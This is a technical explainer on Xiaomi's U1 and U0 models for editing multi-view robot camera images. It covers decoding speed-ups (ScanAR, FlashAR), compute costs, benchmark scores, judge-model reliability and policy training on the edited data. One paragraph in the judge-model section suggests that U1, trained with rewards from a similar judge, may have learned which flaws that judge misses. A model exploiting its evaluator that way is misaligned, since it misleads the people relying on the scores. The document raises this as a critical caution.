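Engineers could stabilise an edit by putting the previous edited moment into the sequence for the model to copy from. However, if U1 has the same 32,768-token limit as Emu3.5, its sequence can hold the original and edited views of only five moments, or a sixth of a second. Engineers could instead keep only the first edited moment as a permanent reference, which takes up about 3,200 tokens. This would help with the head view, where the table hardly changes, but less with the wrist views, because a wrist camera soon reaches parts of the table that the first wrist images did not show in any detail.

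*Augmentron* (2026) describes a system that solves the problem by creating the new scene only once per recording. For each fixed camera, the system takes up to 96 images spread over the demonstration, ignores the pixels that show the robot or the task objects, and takes the median of the remaining values at each pixel. Because the arms move, parts of the table hidden in one image are often visible in another. An image-editing model fills in whatever stays hidden in every image. The system renders the altered scene from each camera's recorded position and pastes the original pixels of the robot and the task objects on top.

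Using only one cloth for the whole recording prevents the pattern from changing halfway through. Pasting also keeps the arm and the apple in place, as long as the system finds their outlines correctly. But pasted pixels keep the lighting of the original room, so an arm filmed under white lamps would still look white in a blue kitchen unless a further step recoloured it. U1 redraws the arm along with everything else, so it can give the arm the right colour but may also get its shape wrong.

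### How U0 used depth maps

U0 relied on its depth maps to protect the shape of a scene. A program called Video Depth Anything estimated them from the recorded images. Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that interprets images, wrote a description of the scene in five parts:

- the workspace, such as the table and its surface
- the background behind it
- irrelevant objects, which play no part in the task
- target objects, which the robot handles
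- the lighting.

Engineers could rewrite one part of the description and keep the other four. U0 then received the depth maps and the new description, and generated colour images to match both.

Splitting the description made it easy to produce many variations. To alter recordings of four tasks, including folding a towel and packing a phone, the U0 team had Qwen3-VL write 1,000 alternative descriptions each for the background, the workspace and the lighting. A program then combined them at random. Three lists of 1,000 give a billion possible combinations for a single recording, although many must look alike. The team left the description of the target objects unchanged, which helped keep the old labels valid.

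In this procedure, U0 never received the original colours. It had to recreate the apple from the words "a red apple" and a grey bump in the depth map, so the new apple could have different markings. This hardly matters for fruit, but it could matter a lot for an earphone case, whose front and back may differ only by a small logo or a thin seam that barely shows in a depth map. Depth estimates also tend to fail on glass and shiny metal.

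Depth maps also make it harder to add or remove objects. If a mug stands on the table, the depth map includes its shape, so a description without a mug contradicts the map. The model can turn the mug into a tin of similar shape more easily than it can remove it. Adding a power bank causes the opposite problem, because the depth map shows a flat table where the power bank should be. U0 could add and remove objects without depth maps, but only in one ordinary picture at a time. In one example from Xiaomi Robotics, it removes a camper van from a forest.

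U1 edits all three views in this direct way. Because it receives the original pixels, it can copy the logo on the earphone case, and an instruction can refer to what is already in the scene, as in "move the carton forward". But U1 has no depth map to specify where every surface belongs, so it has to learn in training which parts of the original to copy exactly.

### How edits fail

The U0 team compared its model with GPT-Image-2, a general image generator from OpenAI. GPT-Image-2 followed the descriptions well, and each image looked convincing alone, but together the images did not show one scene. Objects stood at different distances in different views, surfaces bent, and an object could change identity or position from one camera to the next. 辛 adds that the robot's arm sometimes changed its pose. GPT-Image-2 had no special training for robots, so U1 should make such mistakes less often.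 In Xiaomi's own test, U1 scored highest for agreement between views, but well below the maximum.

U1 may omit an object from one view. If it adds a binder clip to the head view but not to a wrist view that should include it, the policy gets contradictory evidence about a piece of clutter, which probably does little damage. Removing a mug can cause a similar inconsistency if the wrist camera shows only the handle and U1 leaves the handle in place because it does not identify it as part of the mug. The damage is much worse if the apple disappears from the wrist view, because the label then trains the policy to close the gripper on bare cloth.

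Such errors are hard to detect automatically, because an object can be correctly absent from a view if it lies outside the picture or behind a hand. A checking program would need information about where each camera was and what blocked its view.

A shifted arm is easier to detect. In the example head view, a shift of 16 pixels, the width of one patch, places the hand 3.2 centimetres from its position in the robot state. In a wrist view from 20 centimetres, the same shift is 8 millimetres, which is still enough to miss an earbud. For its video generation, the U0 team drew outlines of the robot from the recorded movements, the camera positions and a 3D model of the arms. Engineers could draw the same outlines for an edited image and discard the edit if the arm does not fit them. They could also compare the arm with its outline in the original image, which would not require a 3D model.

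Changes in contact are smaller but may do more harm for their size. The difference between two fingertips touching an apple and stopping just short of it can be a few pixels, which the decoder has to rebuild from a token or two. If the edited image shows a gap when the recorded arm starts to lift, the policy learns to lift before it has a grip. If the image shows contact too early, the policy may learn to keep closing its gripper on an apple it already holds. A program that compares the outlines of whole arms would barely detect either mistake.

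## Producing an image row by row instead of token by token

U1 takes 57.17 seconds to produce a 512 by 512 image on an Nvidia H20, a data-centre chip for the Chinese market, when it uses ordinary decoding and predicts one token at a time. ScanAR, a method from a paper by Qu and colleagues, predicts whole rows at once. Goodtech reports that it reduces U1's time to 4.37 seconds. The method saves time by giving up some of the information a model normally uses to choose each token.

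### Why ordinary decoding is slow

An image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns of tokens takes $H \times W$ sequential passes through the model to generate token by token, because each prediction uses the tokens already picked. A 32 by 32 grid takes 1,024 passes, and doubling the image's height and width raises that to 4,096. During training, the model can predict all the tokens in one pass because the recorded image is already complete.

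In every pass, the chip has to read the model's 34 billion parameters from memory, and ordinary decoding produces only one token per pass. Qu and colleagues found that reading the parameters and the stored results for earlier tokens takes up most of the time. In their test of Emu3.5, a pass took about 61 milliseconds with one new token and 74 milliseconds with 32, so handling 32 tokens at once took only about a fifth longer than handling one.

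### How ScanAR fills the grid

ScanAR produces the first row from left to right as usual. It then produces each later row in a single step, predicting every token from the one directly above it. If rows $i$ and columns $j$ both count from zero, the model picks the token at row $i$ and column $j$ in step

$$s(i,j)=\begin{cases} j & \text{if } i=0\\ W+i-1 & \text{if } i>0\end{cases}$$

In a 32 by 32 grid, the model generates the first row one token at a time, in steps 0 to 31. It then generates all 32 tokens of each later row in a single step, from step 32 for the second row to step 62 for the last. That makes 63 steps, and one extra pass after the first row brings the total to 64, compared with 1,024 for ordinary decoding.

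The extra pass comes from how the model predicts tokens. The model computes the probabilities for another token from a position's hidden state, the list of numbers it has for that position after the last layer. In ordinary decoding, the model uses a patch's hidden state to predict the patch to its right. From the second row on, ScanAR uses it to predict the patch below.

The model generates the first row one token at a time, so the hidden state of the fifth token reflects only the first five tokens of that row. If the model predicted the second row from these states, its predictions for the left side would use less of the picture than those for the right. The model therefore processes the whole first row again without picking new tokens, and this time each position can use every other position in the row. The program uses the new hidden states to predict the second row, then continues with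 the original stored results for the first row.

Later rows don't need a second pass because the model processes all 32 tokens of a row together once the program has picked them. The resulting hidden states already reflect the complete row, so the model can use them to predict the next one.

The attention rule puts this exactly. Let $R_i$ be the positions of row $i$ in the sequence and $b_i$ the first of them. When the model processes position $q$, it can use the positions

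$$\mathcal{V}(q)=\begin{cases}\{k : k\le q\} & \text{if } q \text{ is text or in the first row}\\ \{k : k<b_i\}\cup R_i & \text{if } q \text{ is in a later row } i\end{cases}$$

Text tokens and tokens in the first row of an image can attend to everything up to their own position. A token in a later row can attend to everything before its row and to every token in its own row.

ScanAR applies this rule to each image separately and not to text, so a model can still write a sentence, produce an image and go on writing. If U1 produces its three views one after another, they take 192 passes instead of 3,072, and each view can still draw on the ones before it.

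### Training a model to predict downwards

A model that has only learned to predict the next patch to the right does badly when made to generate several rows at once. ZipAR, an earlier method, does this without retraining by starting each row before the row above is complete. Qu and colleagues tested it on a small image generator with about 120 million parameters. They measured image quality with FID, which compares generated images statistically with real ones and is better when lower. Ordinary decoding scored 5.46 with 256 passes. ZipAR scored 5.69 with 144 passes, but its score rose to 55.96 when it was limited to 60. A ScanAR model trained on the new order from the start scored 5.59 with 32 passes.

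ScanAR's training loss for an image is the next-token loss with a different starting point for each prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,j)}\log P_\theta(y_{i,j}\mid g_{i,j})$$

The sum runs over all $N=H\times W$ positions in the grid. Here $y_{i,j}$ is the correct token, and $g_{i,j}$ is the hidden state that ScanAR uses to predict it. In the first row that is the state of the token to the left (or of the text before the image, for the very first token). In later rows it is the state of the token above. The full loss has two more terms:

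$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\lambda_{\text{txt}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{txt}}+\lambda_{\text{d}}\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{ordinary}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ScanAR}}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{txt}}$ is the usual loss for text and for tokens that mark the structure of an image, and the two $\lambda$ values weight the added terms. The last term compares the model with a frozen copy that still decodes token by token. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far their token probabilities differ after a temperature $\tau$ smooths them. The copy's probabilities show which other tokens are plausible for each patch, while a recorded image gives only the correct one. ScanAR can't fully match the copy, because the copy also uses the tokens to the left.

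Qu and colleagues trained U0 this way for 10,000 steps of 512 samples each. They reduced the weight of the comparison from 0.3 to zero over the first 1,000 steps. With sequences of about 8,000 tokens, a training step took 21.3 seconds, compared with 20.2 seconds for ordinary training. The method added no parameters.

### Choosing neighbours independently

ScanAR treats the tokens of a later row as independent of each other, given everything above them:

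$$P(\text{row } i\mid \text{rows above},\,\mathcal{C})\approx\prod_{j=0}^{W-1}P(y_{i,j}\mid \text{rows above},\,\mathcal{C})$$

The model takes a whole row into account only after the program has picked the row's tokens, when it is too late to change them. In a 32 by 32 grid, the program picks the last token of a row without considering which tokens it picked for the 31 positions to the left.

Suppose U1 adds a power bank four patches wide, and its top edge could equally well start in the current row or the next. An ordinary decoder generates the leftmost patch first and can then match the other three to it. ScanAR samples all four at once, in effect tossing a separate coin for each. The four patches match only one time in eight, and otherwise the power bank gets a ragged top edge. Later rows can adapt to that edge but can't change it.

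The probabilities are rarely that even. Much of an edited image is copied from the original, and where the model has to redraw a gripper, it may give nearly all the probability to a single token. Choosing tokens independently does no harm in those cases. The risk is greatest when the instruction doesn't specify exactly where new content should go. Qu and colleagues warn that the approximation may matter more for images with fine details that depend on each other along a row.

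### The test on Emu3.5

The best evidence on ScanAR's speed comes from the image version of Emu3.5, because Qu and colleagues ran both ways of decoding in the same program, on the same chip and with the same eight prompts. The time per image fell from 64.60 to 4.69 seconds, a 13.8-fold speed-up. The number of passes, counting the end-of-row tokens, fell 16.5-fold, from 1,055 to 64, but each pass took a little longer.

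Both runs also handled guidance in the same way. With guidance, the model makes each prediction twice, once with the instruction and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the instruction more closely. *FlashAR* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that making both predictions in a single pass by itself cut ordinary decoding on Emu3.5 from 189.36 to 103.57 seconds. Comparing a new method with the slower time could therefore almost double its reported speed-up.

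ScanAR scored 82.36 out of 100 on GenEval, the benchmark of objects, colours and positions, and the original Emu3.5 scored 80.48. The gain probably came from the additional 80 million tokens the model trained on to learn ScanAR, rather than from predicting whole rows. Qu and colleagues trained an ordinary decoder on the same data, and it averaged 82.01 over five runs. The remaining difference of 0.35 is too small to be meaningful, given a spread of 0.85 between those runs. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the ordinary decoder trained for 2,000 steps and ScanAR for 20,000.

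The averages don't show that ScanAR did clearly worse on prompts that ask for two different objects, where it scored 87.88 and the ordinary decoder with the same extra data scored 92.22. ScanAR did better at counting, with 69.06 against 66.50.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether choosing the tokens in a row independently damages the image. If it does, a model should have more trouble placing objects side by side, where they share rows, than one above the other. ScanAR got 84.24% of the left-and-right prompts correct and 76.39% of the above-and-below ones. This is reassuring, but they give the split only for ScanAR. Side-by-side prompts may be easier in general, and an ordinary token-by-token decoder might show an even larger gap.

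A gripper drawn one patch too far to the left would not change the GenEval score. The test therefore shows that ScanAR can compose a picture about as well as ordinary decoding, but it does not show that ScanAR places objects precisely enough to edit robot recordings.

### The tests on U0

Qu and colleagues then compared ScanAR with ordinary decoding in three robotics tests. In the first, U0 generated new scenes from 300 sets of depth maps, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the results from 1 to 10. In the second, the model planned 80 robot tasks, writing out each step and producing the camera images that should follow it. The third used 1,000 episodes from WorldArena, a benchmark for robot video.

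| Test and measure | U0, ordinary decoding | U0 with ScanAR |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes: overall score | 7.52 | 7.49 |
| New scenes: agreement between views | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| New scenes: image quality | 8.05 | 7.76 |
| Task plans: time per image | 57.3 s | 5.2 s |
| Task plans: similarity to the first camera images | 0.616 | 0.577 |
| Task plans: exactly correct text | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| Video: overall score | 69.32 | 68.44 |
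| Video: flow score, a measure of motion | 82.38 | 74.97 |

The overall scores hardly change, but some individual scores change more. The drop in image quality is small, but over 300 image pairs it is about five times what chance would normally produce. The lower similarity to the first camera images is more worrying for U1's purpose, because a robot's training images have to keep the original scene. However, planning a task is different from editing, and some of the scene is supposed to change.

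These losses and gains are hard to attribute to ScanAR. ScanAR doesn't change how the model writes text, so it can't explain the large improvement in the text, which Qu and colleagues attribute to the additional training data. They also drew the 80 test tasks from the training portion of that data, so the ScanAR model may have been trained on them.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the U0 comparisons are not fully controlled. The models differ in their starting weights and later training, and in the video test each used its own default settings for picking tokens. The ScanAR models were trained on a narrow mixture of robot plans and videos, which may explain the reduced motion. A fair test would give an ordinary U0 the same extra training, but the team left that for later because it means retraining a 34-billion-parameter model on very long video sequences.

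### What ScanAR does for U1

Producing images row by row makes U1 13.1 times faster, close to the speed-up on Emu3.5. Each image takes 4.37 seconds, so the three views of one moment take 13 seconds. Producing them token by token would take almost three minutes.

Goodtech reports that generating images row by row lowers U1's edit score by 0.28 points out of a maximum of 10, and calls the loss minimal. But U1's published overall score of 6.56 is only 0.04 points above the runner-up's, according to 凤凰网科技, so if the slower version earned that score, the fast version would lose first place. The effect on a robot also depends on how the loss is spread across edits. Slightly blurrier tablecloths in every image would hardly affect the policy, but if a few edits in a hundred put the apple in the wrong place, engineers would have to find and discard them.

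### U0's 82.9-fold speed-up

For U0, Xiaomi had advertised a much larger gain. Xiaomi used an extended version of FlashAR, a method by Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University and the University of Adelaide. FlashAR fills the grid one diagonal at a time, starting with the patch in the top left corner, then the two patches next to it, then the three beyond those, and so on. A 32 by 32 grid has 63 diagonals, so it takes 63 steps.

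For most patches, FlashAR combines one prediction from the left neighbour, $z_h$, with another from the neighbour above, $z_v$:

$$z = g\,z_h+(1-g)\,z_v$$

Each $z$ is a list of scores for all possible tokens, and the model computes the weight $g$, between 0 and 1, separately for each patch. FlashAR also chooses the tokens within a step independently, but it works along diagonals, where neighbouring patches touch only at their corners instead of sharing a side as they do in a row. In Qu and colleagues' test on Emu3.5, FlashAR scored 80.29 on GenEval and took 5.68 seconds per image. It scored lower and took longer than ScanAR, although its diagonal order might be expected to produce cleaner edges.

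FlashAR's downward predictions need their own copy of the model's last layers, while ScanAR makes do with the layers that are already there.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* attributes the 82.9-fold speedup to two changes. FlashAR cut the time to produce a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image on one H20 from 450.77 to 16.56 seconds, a factor of 27.2. vLLM, a program that lets a chip work on many requests together, cut it further to 5.44 seconds, a factor of 3.04.

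The 5.44-second figure is an average over a batch. On the project page, Xiaomi Robotics labels it the latency of a single sample, but the chip was processing up to 28 sequences at a time. Guidance needs two sequences per image, so this probably means 14 images. At an average of 5.44 seconds per image, the whole batch would take 76 seconds, and no image in it would be ready sooner.

The 450.77-second time for ordinary decoding was measured without batching, which can speed up that method too. The 82.9-fold speedup therefore comes from comparing the new method, which used batching, to an old one that did not. The Hugging Face page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* offers ordinary decoding with vLLM but lists no speed for it.

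FlashAR's factor of 27.2 does not make it twice as good as ScanAR, because both methods save more steps on larger images. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, FlashAR cuts 4,096 steps to 127, a 32-fold reduction, and ScanAR would need 128 passes. At U1's 512 by 512, either method reduces the number of steps only about 16-fold.

U1's time of 4.37 seconds is so close to Emu3.5's 4.69 that it was probably also measured by generating one image at a time. If so, batching could reduce the time per image further. When Qu and colleagues sent 64 requests to one chip together, ScanAR averaged 1.15 seconds per image and FlashAR averaged 1.37.

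### The bill for one hour of recordings

An hour of recording at 10 moments a second, with three cameras, contains

$$3{,}600\times 10\times 3=108{,}000$$

images. Suppose U1 edits every one of them separately, at 512 by 512 pixels, and no edit has to be repeated.

| | Ordinary decoding | ScanAR |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 57.17 seconds | 4.37 seconds |
| One hour of recording | 1,715 chip-hours | 131 chip-hours |
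| The same on eight chips | 9 days | 16 hours |
| Four edited versions | 6,860 chip-hours | 524 chip-hours |

All the totals would triple at thirty moments a second, the rate Xiaomi used for its first policy. Neither Goodtech nor 凤凰网科技 gives the rate or computing time for the demonstrations Xiaomi edited with U1.

If a chip rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), editing one hour of footage costs about $3,430 with ordinary decoding and $262 with ScanAR. A company could probably pay an operator to change the tablecloth and record the hour again for $3,430, and perhaps even for $262. If batching brought U1 down to 1.15 seconds per image as well, the hour would cost $69. But the 1.15 seconds comes from 512 by 512 images in general and may be too low for edits, because the model must first process three original images.

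Editing would have a clearer advantage for settings that are expensive to build, such as a different kitchen. Engineers could also save money by editing fewer moments, since neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

### How much memory the model needs

The U0 weights on Hugging Face use two bytes per parameter, so the model's 34 billion parameters take up 68 gigabytes before it generates anything.

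The stored results for earlier tokens come on top. U0 has 64 layers, each with 8 groups of these results. If each group keeps two lists of 128 numbers per token, as in Qwen3-32B, the text model on which Emu3.5 builds, a token needs

$$64\times 8\times 2\times 128\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 0.26\ \text{megabytes}$$

The roughly 6,300 tokens of a three-view edit then take about 1.7 gigabytes of memory, or 3.3 with the second sequence used for guidance. U1 should need about the same amount, since it is the same size and also appears to come from Emu3.5. Running one edit at a time would therefore take somewhat more than 71 gigabytes. That is too much for a gaming graphics card, but it fits on the 96-gigabyte version of the H20, which Zhou and colleagues used to run Emu3.5.

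Large batches need more memory. With 64 requests at once, Qu and colleagues measured a peak of 110.7 gigabytes for ScanAR and 138.8 for FlashAR, so the most efficient way to edit a long recording requires a high-memory chip such as the 141-gigabyte H20. Xiaomi's code for U0 can also spread the model over several chips.

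## How well the edits score

Xiaomi compared U1 with nine general image editors on 336 test cases. U1 came first, but its overall lead over the runner-up was 0.04 points out of 10, which is too small to show that it is the better editor.

### The 336-case test

Xiaomi built the test itself from open robot datasets, according to 杨. Each case has three camera views, and together the cases cover all five kinds of edit. The nine competitors are recent open and closed models that edit ordinary pictures. 凤凰网科技 names two of them, Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst.

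U1 scored 6.75 for following instructions and 6.54 for multi-view consistency, which is how well the three views match in the objects they show and in those objects' positions and appearance. Both scores were higher than any competitor's. Overall, U1 scored 6.56 and Nano Banana 2.1 scored 6.52.

The two published scores average 6.65, so a plain average that comes to 6.56 must include at least one lower score. The obvious candidate is how well U1 preserved the rest of the scene, which was the third goal of its reinforcement learning. If the overall score is the average of three scores with equal weight, the missing one is

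$$3\times 6.56-6.75-6.54=6.39$$

On the same assumption, U1's lead over Nano Banana 2.1 adds up to 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 points across the three scores. If U1 is ahead by more than 0.12 on the two published scores combined, Nano Banana 2.1 must be ahead on the third. 杨 reports that U1 came first overall, in following instructions and in consistency, and a company would normally announce another first place if it had one. Another editor may therefore be better at keeping the gripper and the apple unchanged, which matters most for robot training.

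This depends on a formula that is not in any of the accounts. Xiaomi might instead have multiplied the two published scores for each case and taken the square root, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when the two scores differ. The average across cases could then be 6.56 without a third score.

The accounts don't break the results down by type of edit either. The 336 cases can't be divided equally among the five types, so the overall score may give some types more weight than others. An average can also hide large differences. U0 scored 4.08 overall on ImgEdit, a benchmark that rates edits to single pictures from 1 to 5, but *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* reports 4.72 for style changes and 3.27 for the hybrid category. Qwen-Image was ahead by 0.09 points on style and 0.55 on hybrid. If U1 is similarly uneven, good at changing tablecloths but bad at moving cartons, it would suit robot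 training better than its average suggests.

The choice of test images may also have favored U1. If Xiaomi trained U1 on the open robot datasets it had used for U0, U1's training data included the robots, camera positions and perhaps even the rooms in the test, while a general editor may have been trained on few such images.

### How the other editors handled three views

A general editor has no set way to edit views from three robot cameras, so Xiaomi had to choose one. Xiaomi could have sent each view separately with the same instruction, but this would probably have lowered the editor's consistency score. It could also have supplied all three views with each request, or joined them into one wide picture and cut the result apart. A joined picture lets the editor match colours across the views, but it may shrink each view or blur the borders between them.

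None of 凤凰网科技, 快科技, 杨 or Goodtech says whether Xiaomi had Nano Banana 2.1 edit the three views together or one at a time. With a gap of only 0.04 points, the method could easily decide which model scores higher. If Nano Banana 2.1 edited the views one at a time, it might well win when given all three together.

All the competitors were general editors, so the test also doesn't show how U1 compares with other systems made for robot recordings, such as ERMV.

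### A lead of 0.04 points

A lead of 0.04 points per case adds up to about 13 points over 336 cases. If the judge had given two of Nano Banana 2.1's edits a 9 instead of a 2, the two models would have roughly tied.

The usual way to check such a lead is to compute the difference between the two editors' scores on each case and see how much it varies. If these differences have a standard deviation $s$, the uncertainty of the average difference over $n$ cases is

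$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose $s$ is 2 points, so one editor often beats the other by a point or two on a given case. The standard error is then 0.11, and the 95% margin is about 0.21 points, five times the lead. Xiaomi would need about 9,600 cases to distinguish two editors that are 0.04 points apart. With 336 cases, the lead would be convincing only if $s$ were below 0.37, which would mean the two editors scored nearly the same on almost every case.

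This calculation covers the uncertainty from the choice of test cases. The judge adds more if it gives the same edit a 6 one time and a 7 the next. If its scores for a single edit vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, judging everything a second time would typically change the gap between the two models by about 0.1 points, which alone could reverse their order. Averaging several rounds of judging would reduce this uncertainty, but the accounts contain no mention of repeated judging and no error bars.

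快科技 calls the lead slight, and the two models are best treated as tied. Matching a leading commercial editor is still a good result for a model with public weights, which a company can run without sending its recordings to anyone else.

The fast version of U1 may score below Nano Banana 2.1. Its decoding method, ScanAR, lowers what Goodtech calls the editing score by 0.28 points. If this is the same overall score, and if Xiaomi obtained the 6.56 with ordinary decoding, the fast version scores 6.28. That is 0.24 points below Nano Banana 2.1, and some of the other eight editors could be ahead of it as well. If the 6.56 already belongs to the fast version, ordinary decoding would score 6.84, and the slow version would lead by 0.32 points. In both cases, the loss from fast decoding is seven times the published lead of 0.04 points, so if the loss is negligible, the lead is too.

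### Using an AI model as the judge

A judge model is an AI model that scores another model's output. For each case, it would typically receive the three original images, the three edited ones, the instruction and a description of what each score means. It then returns the scores, often with a written explanation. Using a judge model is much cheaper than paying people to examine the 3,360 sets of images that ten editors produce on 336 cases.

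The judge was probably Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The only source that names it is Le Fil Robotique's *Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026), a summary that the French site labels as written by AI and published without a human reading it first. The summary's other figures for the test match those in the press, which makes the name more believable but doesn't confirm it. If the name is correct, a Google model judged a test in which a Google editor came second, so any bias toward images from Google models would have worked against U1.

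Judge models have trouble with close contests like this one. Bai, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* that existing image-editing tests often fail to reflect human judgement, particularly for the strongest models, because the tasks are too easy and the scoring is too coarse. If two good editors both change the tablecloth as asked, a coarse scale gives them the same mark, even if one bent a gripper finger. Any remaining difference in their average scores then comes from a few difficult cases and from chance.

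Another problem is that U1's reinforcement learning rewarded at least two of the qualities that the test scores. Training for those qualities is reasonable, but if the reward came from a judge model similar to the one in the test, U1 may also have learned which flaws that judge tends to miss. The nine competitors would not have had this training. 凤凰网科技 doesn't identify the model or program that supplied the reward.

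### Why geometry across views is hard to judge

In July 2026, *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* stated that no automatic measure could reliably assess whether several views show one coherent three-dimensional scene. Five months later, Xiaomi published a consistency score for U1 to two decimal places. Judge models may have improved, but the accounts mention no comparison with human ratings that would show this.

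In the carton example, a 7-centimetre move should shift the carton by 35 pixels in the head view and by 140 in the view from a wrist camera 20 centimetres to the side. If U1 shifts it by only 100 pixels in the wrist view, the carton appears to have moved 5 centimetres, which doesn't match the head view. But a correct 7-centimetre move would also produce a 100-pixel shift if the camera were 28 centimetres away. Without knowing the distance to the camera, neither a judge nor a person looking at the images could tell the two cases apart, except by clues such as the size of the gripper.

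A program that knows the position of each camera could measure the error. Each image of the carton's corner defines a straight line from the camera into the scene, and the real corner must lie somewhere on that line. The lines from two cameras should meet. If the cameras are at $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the lines run in directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, they miss each other by

$$e=\frac{\left|(c_2-c_1)\cdot(d_1\times d_2)\right|}{\lVert d_1\times d_2\rVert}$$

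A consistent pair of views gives a distance near zero. Two lines can still meet in the wrong place, such as 10 centimetres above the table, so the program would also have to check the height of the meeting point. The method needs exact camera positions, which not every dataset includes, and a corner that both cameras can see. It would work for the carton but not for checking the colour of a cloth or detecting that a power bank is missing from one view. A judge model is more useful in those cases.

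Xiaomi could also test how small an error its judge can detect by using real recordings, in which the three views agree perfectly. It could replace one wrist image with the image from half a second later, or shift an object in it by a known number of pixels, and have the judge score the result. If the score doesn't fall until the object has moved by 5 centimetres, a high consistency score doesn't rule out errors of 2 centimetres, which are enough to make a robot miss an apple.

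### What people preferred in U0's images

For U0, Xiaomi had people judge consistency. The team wrote 400 scene descriptions with the help of a language model. Half described ordinary indoor workplaces for a robot, and the harder half could describe any setting. U0 and GPT-Image-2 each generated a set of views for every description. The team also gave GPT-Image-2 reference images of the robot arm from several cameras to make the comparison fairer.

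Annotators saw the two results side by side, in random order, and chose the better one. They considered whether objects kept their positions, sizes and overlaps across the views, and whether the images matched the description. Xiaomi Robotics reports that U0 won 62.0% of the easy comparisons and 68.5% of the hard ones. In a second test, both models received a new description and depth maps of an existing scene, and U0 won 82.0% of the easy comparisons and 79.3% of the hard ones.

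These margins are too large to be luck. If each description counted once, 62.0% is 124 wins out of 200, and two equally good models would produce a result at least that lopsided less than once in a thousand tests. By contrast, a lead of 0.04 points with a standard deviation of 2 corresponds to a win rate of about 51%.

The two results are not directly comparable, since the models, tasks and opponents all differ. U0's win over GPT-Image-2 also doesn't show how human judges would rate U1 against Nano Banana 2.1. It does show that in July people could see a clear difference between a model trained on robot views and a general one. The difference came mainly from consistency, as *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* describes the two models as about equal at following descriptions. However, the published win rates combine both criteria, and the paper gives no figure for how often annotators agreed.

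The U0 team supplemented the second human test with measurements on its 300 scenes. A program estimated the distance to every pixel in a generated image and in the original recording, and counted the pixels where the two distances, $d$ and $d^{*}$, were close:

$$\max\left(\frac{d}{d^{*}},\,\frac{d^{*}}{d}\right)<1.25$$

On the easy scenes, 80.2% of U0's pixels passed, compared with 53.1% of GPT-Image-2's. A second measurement compared object outlines by dividing the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover, so identical outlines score 1. U0 averaged 0.76 and GPT-Image-2 0.41.

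These measurements are repeatable and don't depend on a judge's taste. But the distance test is lenient. For a surface 80 centimetres from the camera, it accepts anything from 64 to 100 centimetres, so a cup could be more than 15 centimetres too close and still pass. The outline measure is stricter. If a square object 7 centimetres wide shifts sideways by 2 centimetres, the score drops from 1 to 0.56. Both measures compare each view with its own original, so they detect inconsistencies between views only indirectly.

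The outline measure would suit U1's edits well. When an instruction concerns only the tablecloth, the outlines of the arms, the apple and the bag should stay the same, so engineers could calculate the score for those objects alone.

### Why a high score may not mean useful training data

The score for following instructions matters less for robot training than it seems to, because the policy never receives the editing instruction. If engineers ask for a red tablecloth and U1 produces an orange one in all three views, the edit loses points but is about as useful for training, since the recorded movement is still correct and the policy still trains on images of a new tablecloth.

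A harmful edit can also score well. If U1 paints a perfect red cloth but moves the apple by 2 centimetres, the apple shifts by only 10 pixels in the example head view, so a judge may well miss the error and give the edit a 9.

Averages don't show how often this happens. A consistency score of 6.54 could mean that nearly every edit has moderate flaws, or that about two thirds are perfect and the rest useless. The second would be much better for engineers who can detect and discard the failures. If they can't, an editor with a lower average but no serious failures may be safer. For example, an editor that scores 7 on 95% of cases and 0 on the rest averages 6.65, more than one that always scores 6.5. But at ten moments a second, a 5% failure rate would produce 1,800 bad moments in every hour of edited footage.

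The test also scores each edit separately, so it doesn't measure variety. An editor that answers every request for "a different tablecloth" with the same blue check could score as well as one that paints a new pattern each time, though the second is far more valuable for a policy that must work in unfamiliar rooms. Because the test covers only single moments, it also doesn't measure whether the pattern stays the same throughout a recording.

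Some of the 336 cases involve edits that Xiaomi would have little reason to apply to old recordings. For example, an editor may deserve full marks for moving the object a robot is about to grasp, even though the recorded movement no longer matches the new images. Doing better on these cases raises the overall score without improving the training data.

A laboratory could test whether the scores predict usefulness by editing the same demonstrations with U1, Nano Banana 2.1 and a few weaker models, then training a copy of the same policy on each set. If the policies' success rates followed the order of the scores, engineers could use the scores to choose an editor. According to 快科技, Xiaomi's robot experiment compared only training with U1's edits and training without them.

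## Training robots on edited demonstrations

Xiaomi tested U1's edits by training a policy on them and running it on a real two-armed robot. In unseen settings, the policy completed about one attempt in nine when trained only on real demonstrations, and about four in five when also trained on edited copies. That gap is much too large to be luck, but it is less clear how much of the gain required an editor like U1, because the published accounts describe only this one comparison.

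### The policy Xiaomi used

The policy was Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which had gone through two stages of general training before Xiaomi adapted it to the test tasks. For the first stage, Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people working in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors, using handheld grippers like those at the end of a robot's arms. The recordings contain the grippers' movements as well as camera images, so a policy can learn from them much as it learns from robot demonstrations.

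Because writing instructions for that many recordings by hand would have taken far too long, Xiaomi had a program cut them into segments of equal length and an AI model, Qwen3.5-27B, describe how the grippers and objects changed in each one. This took about two weeks for the whole collection. From these descriptions, the policy learned to produce the movements that lead to a described result, such as a lid ending up on a jar. In the second stage, it trained on more than 10,000 hours of recordings from various robots and learned to move robot arms and follow commands such as "close the jar".

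辛 (2026), in *10万小时训出“开箱即用”机器人基座模型，小米国内率先验证具身智能Scaling Law*, reports that the policy's errors in predicting movements fell steadily as the team increased the handheld recordings from 2,500 to 20,000 hours. Larger versions of the policy also made smaller errors. Xiaomi built three versions, with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters, but it is unclear from the accounts of the U1 test which one it used.

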